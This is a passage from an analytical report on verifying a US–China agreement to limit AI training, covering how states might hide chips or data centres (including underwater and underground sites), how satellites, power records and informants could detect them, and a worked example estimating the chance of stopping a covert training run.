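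Google had trained its Gemini models across more than one data centre by 2024, which shows that the method works on a large scale. But Google used its own fast network and had no reason to hide the traffic, so its success is weak evidence of how well a state could do this secretly over ordinary connections.

This route defeats the simplest form of monitoring, watching only the largest buildings. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (chips with the combined capacity of 16 H100s) outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000. Yet 80 H100s, or five clusters of 16, could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a cap on each site would not by itself enforce the cap on training. Monitors would also have to know who controls the small clusters, so Baker and colleagues count all the chips under one controller as a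 single cluster, wherever they are. A cheater aiming for 10²⁷ operations would need about 5,000 clusters of 16 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

### Needing less computation

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The draft treaty and Scher and Thiergart both rely on an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Training it would then need no approval under the draft treaty, whereas today it would be at the threshold for a ban.

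Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of seven, or nearly two years' progress at once. A state can save more by starting with a finished model and training it further, so the draft sets a separate limit on further training, at one-tenth of its main limit.

A state could stay below the compute threshold, and so never break the rule, yet still get the capability that the threshold was supposed to prevent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a general ban that covers even unlisted poisons such as Novichok, but a compute threshold has no similar ban behind it.

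Whether this makes the agreement useless depends on its purpose. Better methods also help developers who comply, so a state with many declared chips may stay ahead of a cheater with few. That would be enough if the parties mainly feared falling behind each other, but not if they feared a particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, which would be dangerous even if a rival had a better model.

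The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Baker and colleagues expect that no fixed limit can hold forever. They propose using verification to learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than permanent prevention, but an agreement could achieve it even if the computation needed keeps falling.

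### Other countries and stolen models

Because an agreement between two powers leaves out every other country, a cheater could rent chips abroad or help a friendly government build a data centre. The draft treaty would normally bar exports of AI chips to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips located in member countries, but inspectors would monitor those chips, and the members could later stop the rentals too.

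Even when monitors detect a forbidden run abroad, they may not know whom to blame. The company that owns the chips may not know what its customer is doing, and the government may not know what the company is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring both the company and the government to report violations, so that failing to report becomes evidence against them. This duty would bind only countries that had accepted it. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join if the United States and China lead and apply pressure where necessary. There is no direct evidence for that, and Roberts, studying older treaties, found that many governments were indifferent to violations that did not threaten them.

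A state could avoid training altogether by stealing the other power's model weights. The agreement allows large declared runs, so each power would keep producing models that the other might want. Copying the weights would leave no forbidden training run or missing chips to discover. The thief would need chips only to run the model, and a small operation might need very few.

Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme doesn't cover the theft of model weights because it tracks chips. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights in a small number of guarded data centres, mainly so that monitors can watch every use of the model. They warn that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. Inspection could also expose the model to theft, so Baker and colleagues want checks that keep the model private, as in the OpenMined demonstration. A treaty that stopped frontier training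 would reduce the problem, since there would be no new frontier models to steal.

### Can an agreement restrict research?

The draft treaty would restrict research to slow the fall in computing needs. The restrictions would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. An international body would classify each activity as banned or allowed under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

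Controlling chips would not be enough to enforce this. In an early study of recent advances in AI methods, summarised by one of the institute's researchers, about two-thirds of the advances came from work that used less computing power than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds took fewer than 10²² operations. The draft's chip rules would therefore have affected only about a third of them. But the study did not account for the fact that researchers often have to test an idea on a large model before they know whether it is useful.

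The draft uses this need for large tests by having inspectors check that every training run above 10²² operations uses only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. A cheater would then need hidden chips to test new ideas on a large scale, which makes the search for those chips more important.

The other approach is to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. The institute estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and reports a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. Monitors could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and place auditors inside the companies. The institute's researcher guessed that progress would slow to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 stopped working on advanced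 AI. A hundredfold fall in computing needs would then take more than 12 years instead of four, so the measure would delay progress even if the research continued elsewhere.

The guess is too uncertain to plan around, and monitoring researchers has a larger problem when the cheater is a government. Monitors would start with well-known researchers, but a government could train others or recruit from the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. A small team would also have fewer members who might defect, as Pasechnik did from the Soviet biological programme. The plan also assumes that people do most of the research, which becomes less true as companies hand more of it to their AI systems. Inspectors would then have to watch what finished models are doing, which would probably be much harder than detecting the training of a new one, according to the draft.

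The institute's team admits that it has no good working definition of restricted research and has not decided how to verify the ban. The draft forbids work that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI, but rival governments could easily disagree about what is significant. A method developed for reading medical scans might also improve a general model. As with biological weapons, inspectors could see the work and still disagree about its purpose.

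Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it. The law shows that a government can restrict a field of research at home, although courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows it to cover private work. It is weaker evidence that two rivals could police each other's research. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to track researchers, and suggest limiting that risk through narrow legal authority and control by several countries.

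Research restrictions would probably do more to slow open progress than to catch a small secret team. Slower open progress could still hinder a cheater, who would otherwise get many improvements from other people's publications.

### How other analysts divide the problem

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early list of ten monitoring methods, sorted by the cooperation they require. Five, including satellites and customs data, need little or none. Three are inspections, which need the suspected country's permission, and two need chips with special features. Sorting the methods this way helps a government see what it could do alone. Wasil and colleagues name ways to evade the methods, but a list that starts from the monitors' tools can easily miss a route that none of them addresses. The paper also leaves the forbidden use of finished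 models to later work.

Scher and Thiergart start from three monitoring goals: locating chips, checking whether known chips are doing a large training run, and checking whether test results are genuine. A state could cheat on the third by giving inspectors a different model from the one it uses, which is a kind of cheating missing from Koopmanschap and Barten's three groups. Scher and Thiergart chose these goals as illustrations and don't claim that the list covers every violation.

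In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues divide agreements into five families, such as sharing knowledge, pooling resources and regulating AI. They assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency and that computing needs may fall quickly, so their proposals have to cope with two evasion routes that Koopmanschap and Barten mostly leave for later. They judge that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their division is better for choosing an agreement than for listing ways to break one, because the same hidden chips could undermine agreements in several families.

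Baker and colleagues ask whether a state's declarations are accurate, whether the declared work is allowed, whether known data centres are doing undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. These questions fit the agreement between the United States and China well, but only for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a run just over the draft treaty's limit could be too small for their methods.

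As in the Livermore example, a careful cheater will cheat in whichever of these four areas the monitors check least well, so improving the other checks achieves little. The exception is a cheater who combines several small violations, such as some hidden chips and some unrecorded work in a declared data centre. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the amount that would matter overall.

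## How well could a hidden AI computing facility be found?

Monitors would have a good chance of finding a hidden facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents during its construction, and very little chance of finding one with 100. If the owner makes no effort to hide the site, detection becomes much harder below about 10,000. Researchers know much less about how well a determined government could hide a site larger than that.

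### What satellites can see

A large AI data centre needs a lot of outdoor equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for mapping data centres lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the distinguishing features in satellite images. Cooling is the hardest of these to do without, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

Satellites are best at following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the owner's announcements. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Once a data centre opens, little changes outside except the vehicles. A facility finished before an agreement began would therefore attract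 less attention, although analysts who suspected it for another reason could look for its construction in old images.

Images also give a rough idea of a site's capacity. Epoch AI estimates it by counting cooling equipment. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, this method gives 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. The estimate is precise enough to show that the site is enormous, but not to detect 10,000 undeclared chips inside it, which would draw only 10 to 20 megawatts.

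Thermal cameras may help find facilities on land. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can pick out heat sources 3.5 metres across, and the Federation of American Scientists expects it to show useful detail at data centres. A warm roof could distinguish a working data centre from an ordinary warehouse, but perhaps not from a factory, which is also warm.

### Where does the 10-megawatt figure come from?

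In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how detection becomes less reliable as facilities get smaller. They concluded that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. The table summarises their reasoning, which assumes about one kilowatt per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Prospects of detection |
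|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Difficult to conceal, but monitors can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

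The drop below 10 megawatts comes from cooling, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore suspicious. The share is 43 percent among larger buildings, so the same towers would look normal beside a big factory.

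The claim that satellites can reliably identify data centres above 10 megawatts rests only on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

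Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, but they don't report how many large sites it included. If there were 20, a method that finds only 86 percent of such sites would still have a 5 percent chance of finding them all. They also don't report a false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms in a search of a million buildings.

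The Federation of American Scientists is much more doubtful. It says satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, even very large ones, and that automated detection is still "primarily conceptual". These views are compatible if 10 megawatts is the size at which someone looking at the right image could recognise an undisguised data centre. Searching a whole country for that image is harder, and the classifier's results don't show that anyone can do it.

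Intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help.

### Power, records and people

A data centre uses about the same amount of electricity day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. A steady 10-megawatt load shows up in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A 100-kilowatt load could belong to any of millions of American businesses. Monitors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a cheating government could prevent.

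A cheater could avoid the grid by generating its own power, but generators can be visible too. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, 20 more than the permits covered. A nuclear reactor would be less obvious. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so a state might be able to generate enough power in secret.

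Building permits, company documents and sales records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, but such records become scarcer as sites get smaller, even in an open country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some American data centres will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases. It adds that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. A large site needs big transformers and chillers from specialised suppliers, but a small one can use the same equipment as a supermarket. The chips may also be among those that nobody has traced to an owner.

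People can reveal what a building is for, which satellite images often don't show. Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible to look for secret AI work through spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews, and they judge that these methods could be available within a year. Smaller facilities, however, have fewer employees who could talk.

### Could a state hide a data centre under the sea?

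A data centre on the seabed has no roof or cooling towers for a satellite to photograph. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could carry out a secret training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. They concluded that a rich and patient state probably could, but would find it easier to hide the chips on land.

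Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale. Between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a steel capsule at a depth of 36 metres off Orkney, Scotland. The capsule drew 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off the island of Hainan.

The secret run would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much as Natick. The chips would draw about 70 megawatts, and the rest would go to other processors, power supplies and network equipment. At 2 megawatts per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Nobody has independently verified an underwater capsule that powerful.

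Supplying power to an undersea facility looks feasible, because undersea cables routinely carry a gigawatt. Cooling is easier than on land, and took only 3 percent of the total power in the first trial of Project Natick, Microsoft's underwater data center.

Repairs are the most serious obstacle. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can recover from some interruptions, but others require a technician to clean a fibre or replug a connector. Today's capsules have to be brought to the surface for that.

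Natick's record looks more encouraging. Fewer than 1 percent of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. But Natick contained no AI chips, and Teague and colleagues don't expect the sealed atmosphere to reduce failures in optical links in the same way.

The network is also difficult to lay out. Copper cables between racks work over about 3 metres, and the optical cables in the first layer of the network reach about 50 metres. A square grid of 100 capsules spaced 30 metres apart would be about 270 metres wide, so the capsules would also need longer connections. A state could install many spare links and chips to avoid repairs, but this would require more equipment and take much longer.

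#### Heat

All that power ends up warming the sea. Teague and colleagues estimate the temperature rise by dividing the heat by the amount of water that carries it away:

temperature rise = P / (c × v × w × d)

P is the heat output, c is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster, and d is the depth of water that the heat mixes through. A 200-megawatt cluster 100 metres wide, with 10 metres of mixing, would warm the water by 0.3°C in a current of 0.17 metres per second. That is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be much easier to notice.

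Satellites have tracked warm water for 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant produced about 5,900 megawatts and released its heat at the surface. HotSat-2's sharper images don't solve the problem of detecting weaker or submerged heat sources, because it lacks the pair of infrared channels that other satellites use to correct sea temperature readings for moisture in the air.

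#### Sound

Transformers hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the power supply. Teague and colleagues put the combined sound of the capsules at 127 to 147 decibels, measured a metre away, and assume that a monitor needs about 75 to pick it out. The sound can therefore lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way. In shallow water the loss is roughly:

loss = 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres)

This gives a range of 3 to 60 kilometres, which they narrow to 5 to 20 because the seabed and the waves weaken the sound further. The estimate is very rough because they allow an error of 15 decibels in the source's loudness, which changes the range tenfold by this formula.

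The US Navy's network for hearing submarines depends on a layer of deep water that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, so it would be little help in detecting capsules 35 metres down. Monitors would probably have to place sensors inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Even then, wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators produce the same hum as the capsules. An underwater drone with sonar could map the capsules, but an alert host country would probably detect the drone. Teague and colleagues therefore think an agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly.

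#### Light and radar

Neither ordinary cameras nor radar satellites can detect a capsule 35 metres underwater, but both can monitor the ships and shipyards needed to build and install it. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables this project would need. Large ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar can reveal one that has stopped doing so. Teague and colleagues assume only 20 to 30 shipyards could build the capsules.

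This makes construction the best time to detect the project. Repairs would provide further chances, since ships would have to keep returning to the same place. But monitors might miss a cable laid before the agreement or during ordinary commercial work.

### Underground and disguised sites

Teague and colleagues think that hiding a data centre in a mine, or disguising it as an ordinary industrial building, is a more likely way to cheat than putting it under the sea. Technicians could reach the equipment easily, and normal business would explain the deliveries and staff. This is plausible, but they offer only a brief comparison and no calculations for land sites.

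Space would not be a serious obstacle to hiding a data centre underground. If 10,000 H100-equivalents need 2,000 square metres, 100,000 need about 20,000 square metres, or 100,000 cubic metres with 5-metre ceilings. That is about one and a half times the volume of the cavity needed to muffle a 1-kiloton nuclear test in salt, but a data centre is easier to accommodate than a test because it can occupy many separate rooms or an existing mine.

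The heat is harder to hide. Carrying away 150 megawatts takes about 3.6 cubic metres of water per second if the water warms by 10°C, and discharging that warm water into a lake or slow river could reveal the site. Cooling with air would require large vents.

Monitors could also try to detect vibrations from cooling machinery. Koopmanschap and Barten think seismic sensors could help find underground facilities, but the sensors have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Operators could also evade them by damping the machinery. Scher and Thiergart add that monitors who detect underground construction may not be able to tell whether it is a data centre.

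### How long could a secret project last?

The most detailed public estimate of the size of a covert project accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligent AI until 2040. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the forecasters estimate with 80 percent probability that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing before the agreement began. They assume that China starts a year early, both governments act competently, and the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion.

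The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. That is less than 1 percent of the about 200 million the world has by early 2029 in the scenario. The project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

These figures describe what a cheater might have hidden on the first day. Whether it stays hidden long enough depends on the risk of exposure after that and on what the cheater is trying to do. At the rate used earlier for training, 100,000 H100s would take a little over nine months to perform 10²⁷ operations. At a constant 20 percent annual risk of exposure, the cheater would have an 84 percent chance of finishing that run in secret, but only an 11 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years. At 50 percent a year, the chance of finishing would still be 58 percent. Construction would add to the risk of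 exposure.

The 20 and 50 percent figures are illustrative, because there is no publicly known covert AI project from which to measure the real risk. Two older violations, neither of which needed the power supply of a large data centre, provide conflicting evidence. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than a decade before Pasechnik defected, while East Germany's SS-23s came to light after almost two years.

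The scenario's developers think monitors would very probably detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents by 2040. They are less confident of this if new tools, such as reliable lie detectors, don't become available.

### Will hidden facilities become harder to find?

The same computing needs less power each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At those rates, 10 megawatts would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 23,000 two years later. Analysts who can recognise any site above 10 megawatts in satellite images would therefore miss larger and larger clusters.

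Better training methods add to the effect. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and chips do 1.6 times as much per watt each year, the power needed falls almost fivefold a year. Within two years, a training run that takes 150 megawatts today would need less than 10, assuming the cheater can get new chips. With a hidden stock of old chips, whose efficiency stays the same, it would take about two and a half years.

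Forum users discussing the AI Futures Project's scenario disagreed about whether progress will keep helping small projects. One critic expected researchers to find and publish a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on scale. If that is right, many published improvements would help a small hidden cluster less than the threefold figure suggests. But the commenter gave no evidence for the 90 percent figure, and one efficient method might be enough for a small cluster to produce superhuman AI.

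Automation could also reduce the number of potential informants. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the yearly risk of exposure is 39 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If AI systems do most of the work and only 50 people know, it falls to 5 percent.

The remaining informants would become more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will fill other sources of information with disinformation and noise. It also warns that security services might use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate, which could make meeting those sources more dangerous.

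Automation is likely to replace programmers and researchers sooner than the people who build and repair data centres. A large site would still need electricians, construction crews, suppliers and technicians, many of whom would see enough to become suspicious. Losing potential informants to automation therefore matters most when the target is a small research group with few chips, which satellites would probably miss too.

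Large secret projects will leave industrial traces even if chips keep improving. At the efficiency that Epoch AI forecasts for Omaha in 2028, the median secret stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 650 megawatts. A state could divide the stock among 65 sites of 10 megawatts each, but would then have to supply, staff and conceal all of them.

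## How should a cheater-centred analysis of an AI agreement be built?

An analyst should first specify what the agreement forbids and what the cheater wants, then ask whether other governments would notice each step the cheater must take in time to act. Timing matters more for AI than for missiles because a cheater can copy a finished model and hide the copy almost anywhere. In an example with invented probabilities, governments have a 21 percent chance of stopping a secret training run. Less favourable guesses lower that to 2 percent, and more favourable ones raise it to 67 percent.

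### The procedure

1. Fix the agreement's text, including the compute threshold and the chips it covers.
2. Say what capability the cheater wants and by what date.
3. List the routes to it, including any that the proposed monitoring ignores.
4. Break each route into the steps that the cheater can't skip.
5. For each step, name the signature, the means of detecting it, and the smallest facility for which that means works.
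6. Look for anything that could defeat several of those means at once.
7. Estimate what the evasion costs and how long it delays the cheater.
8. Judge whether success would matter and how much time an alarm would leave for a response.
9. Compare the result with having no agreement.
10. Repeat the analysis on a fixed schedule, and sooner if training methods suddenly improve.

The analysis should start with the agreement's text, because the text determines what evidence monitors need. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a monitoring system, argues that the hardest violation to catch is running an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Measuring total computation would not reveal this, so the draft proposes keeping a record of every piece of work the chips do. An agreement that limits only the size of training runs could be verified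 with much less evidence.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a detection measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". An analyst who finds this point for each measure can see which one will fail first as the computation needed for a violation falls.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China sign the agreement that Daley imagines, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Larger training runs remain lawful if the parties declare them, so a cheater hides a run to gain surprise. It wants to train a model above the threshold within 18 months without the other side knowing.

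The cheater leaves 20,000 H100-equivalents out of its first declaration and installs them in a converted industrial building. The chips would cost about $625 million at 2025 prices, and the site would draw about 20 megawatts. Training takes nearly five months once the building is ready. If the conversion takes a year, secrecy delays the cheater by about 16 months, because a declared data centre with 100,000 chips could do the same run in a month. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a rival could train an equally capable model after that delay with about a quarter of the computation.

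All the probabilities in the table are invented, because nobody has published detection rates for concealed AI sites.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounts reveal the missing chips | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Satellites, suppliers or power records reveal the conversion | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Someone who knows about the project talks | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Five months of training give the site away | 2% | 10% | 20% |
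| **At least one of these happens, if they are independent** | 16% | 51% | 83% |
| No cover story defeats all the checks at once | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Governments act before the model is finished | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| **Governments stop the run** | 2% | 21% | 67% |

The last row multiplies the three rows above it. In the middle case that is 0.51 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.21.

The low figure for chip accounts is consistent with governments tracing nearly all existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of them. The remaining 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, or 15 times what this cheater needs. In *Plan A*, the project describes its modelling of covert projects as a "current best guess".

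The building is harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could examine that many sites one by one, so the cheater would need a building that doesn't look like a data centre.

A cover story can make the checks less independent by explaining several warning signs at once. If the cheater says the building houses secret military equipment, that explains the guards, the power use and the staff's silence. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, but the layers are less independent for a hidden site. Three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, which reveal most about chips that inspectors already know about. Two others, whistleblower programmes and interviews, depend on the same staff, so a small, loyal team could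 defeat both. The remaining layer is national intelligence.

An analyst can find the assumption that matters most by changing each one in turn from its low to its high value while keeping the others at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Chance of stopping the run |
|---|---|
| Governments act in time | 11–32% |
| No cover story defeats all the checks | 15–28% |
| Chip accounts | 18–29% |
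| Signs of the conversion | 18–27% |
| Someone talks | 19–25% |
| Signs of the training | 20–24% |

The result depends most on how quickly governments respond. Response speed matters for every alarm, whereas better chip accounts improve only one of several ways to raise one. Perfect chip accounts would lift the middle result only to 42 percent, and the result would be zero if governments never acted in time.

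This ranking depends partly on the ranges chosen. If analysts could narrow the chance of a timely response to between 50 and 70 percent, the cover story would matter most. The example also gives every alarm the same chance of a timely response, although an alarm about the first declaration would leave more than a year to act and one in the last week of training would leave almost no time. A fuller analysis would estimate that chance separately for each stage.

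The middle result is just enough to deter a government that would lose four times as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded. The low result would deter almost nobody. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might ignore even the high one.

It is harder to calculate whether the finished model would matter. *A system overview* asks its readers what scale of covert evasion would be consequential, which suggests that specialists have not agreed on an answer. The parties should agree on one before anyone estimates the odds. Otherwise, each side can later choose the level of cheating that suits its argument.

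Without an agreement, the same government could train the model quickly and in secret without breaking any rule. Other countries would have only their own intelligence, with no chip accounts and no right to ask questions. The agreement therefore improves their chances of detecting the training even in the low case, but an analyst also has to count its drawbacks. Inspections can reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, and a government that trusts the agreement too much may neglect its defences.

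### What changes when the subject is AI

A missile that could threaten a city needed roughly the same factory in 1989 as in 1987, but the computation needed for a given AI capability may fall by a factor of nine in two years. The model in the example would then take about 10²⁵ operations to train, and a state could train it without declaring anything.

If the parties lower the threshold to match, the cheater needs about 2,200 chips and 2 megawatts, a site too small for satellites to recognise reliably. If the chances of noticing the chips, the building and the staff all drop to their low values, the middle estimate of the chance of stopping the run falls from 21 to 10 percent. Lowering the threshold therefore keeps the rule relevant but not enforceable. An analysis done at signing could be badly out of date within two years, so an annual review seems the minimum.

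A training threshold can also lose its meaning because, as Daley points out, reasoning models can gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. An analyst has to check each year whether what the agreement measures is still related to the danger.

Because AI models can be copied, detecting a violation after training ends may be too late to reverse it. Inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy an SS-20 missile and know that it was gone, but when they watch someone delete a model, another copy may exist elsewhere. The analyst should therefore report the chance of detecting the violation before training ends, rather than the chance of detecting it eventually.

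Late detection can still be useful. Running a model for many users takes many chips, which governments might find and shut down, and knowing about the model gives them time to prepare defences. But late detection may be nearly worthless if the model's main use, such as helping to design a biological weapon, needs few chips. To get earlier warning, Daley wants checks that work during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in stages, which could include extra inspections and the suspension of market access.

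Ambiguous alarms could use up the time this saves. *A system overview* gives the example of a digital record that fails to match, which could mean cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory. An alarm deters much less if a cheater can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement won't last if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating. The draft therefore suggests testing the system to learn its usual false alarms, and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly revealing checks that ends with a finding of error or intent. In the worked example, such a procedure could raise the most important figure.

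### Who should do the work?

Intelligence agencies know what their satellites and informants can detect, so they can estimate the chances of detecting cheating, which outsiders have to guess. But they work for governments that may already favour or oppose the agreement, and the public may never learn how they reached their figures, as with the SS-20 estimates in 1988.

An independent panel can publish its reasoning, as the six experts on chemical weapons did in 1994, but it has less access to intelligence, and many of the AI specialists who could serve on it work for companies that the agreement would restrict. A joint team would give both governments the same results to argue from, but neither would show the other its best hiding place or its weakest sensor.

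Dividing the work among several groups makes more sense than giving it all to one. A joint team could test the instruments for declared data centres, because both governments have to trust them. National teams could study hidden sites, because assessing them depends on secret intelligence. An independent panel could review whatever the governments were willing to share, then publish the range of results. Daley suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises, which wouldn't have to wait for a treaty.

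His August 2026 proposal for testing doubts without publishing an evasion manual starts with an agreed threat model, which describes the cheater, for example as a state with 20,000 hidden chips and full control of its own records. Some tests could be public. For the rest, a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust, would release its conclusions but not its methods.

Nobody outside the panel can check those conclusions, so an American senator would have to believe a group that included Chinese experts, and officials in Beijing would have to believe one that included Americans. Daley accepts that the panel can't create shared assurance unless the parties trust its members, its handling of secrets and its wording of results.

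Each government could run blind tests by planting violations that only its own staff knew about, as the FT-34 organisers did with fake weapons. The panel could then publish how many violations the inspectors caught and how many false accusations they made, so that outsiders could judge the inspectors' record without learning how the evasion methods worked. It would be much easier to test inspectors at declared data centres than to test whether they can find hidden ones, because a government would be unlikely to build a secret 20-megawatt site just for a test.

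Baker and colleagues also want people to attack verification technology before governments rely on it. They suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, could do this. A public contest might find weaknesses that a small panel would miss, but it would not reproduce a state's best effort. *A system overview* notes that a state could practise in secret on a copy of the system and use only the attacks that worked.

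### Should governments run a shadow project?

If governments halted advanced AI development, they would gradually know less about what a small secret team could achieve. An international authority could try to find out by running a supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as it thinks a cheater might have hidden. In the worked example, that would mean giving researchers 20,000 H100-equivalents and seeing how much progress they make.

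This would replace a guess with a measurement, and companies already pay friendly hackers to break into their networks for a similar reason. The threefold yearly fall in computing needs comes from a period of open competition and might not continue under a halt. After ten years, the true requirement could be far from the estimate, and inspectors would not know whether to search for 10,000 chips or 100.

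But the project might build the system that the agreement is meant to prevent. Someone could steal the model, or a researcher could take the methods to a real secret project. The parties would also have to believe that supervision made the work safe. If it did, they could have allowed supervised development instead of a halt.

The measurement would also be incomplete. A better team might succeed where the shadow team failed, and a shadow team that succeeded might have used ideas that no cheater would think of.

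Researchers could instead try to reproduce existing models with fewer and fewer operations, a more limited project that looks preferable. It would show how fast the number of operations needed was falling without creating a more capable model, although efficient methods could still leak. It would provide less evidence about whether a small team could go beyond existing models. Under an agreement like Daley's, which allows declared runs to continue, monitors could learn much of this from the declared work and would hardly need a shadow project.

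### Objections

No list of evasion routes is complete. Analysts can reduce the risk of missing one by starting from what any cheater needs, such as chips, power, skilled people or an existing model to steal. For example, a data centre hidden in a new way still needs electricity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) does something similar when it groups 28 monitoring mechanisms by what they target, including covert projects, declared organisations and declared chips. But it ranks them by informally weighing costs and benefits, and it leaves out the options that seemed least promising. Any such scheme could still miss a method that needs almost no chips and few people, so analysts should state that each estimate covers only known routes.

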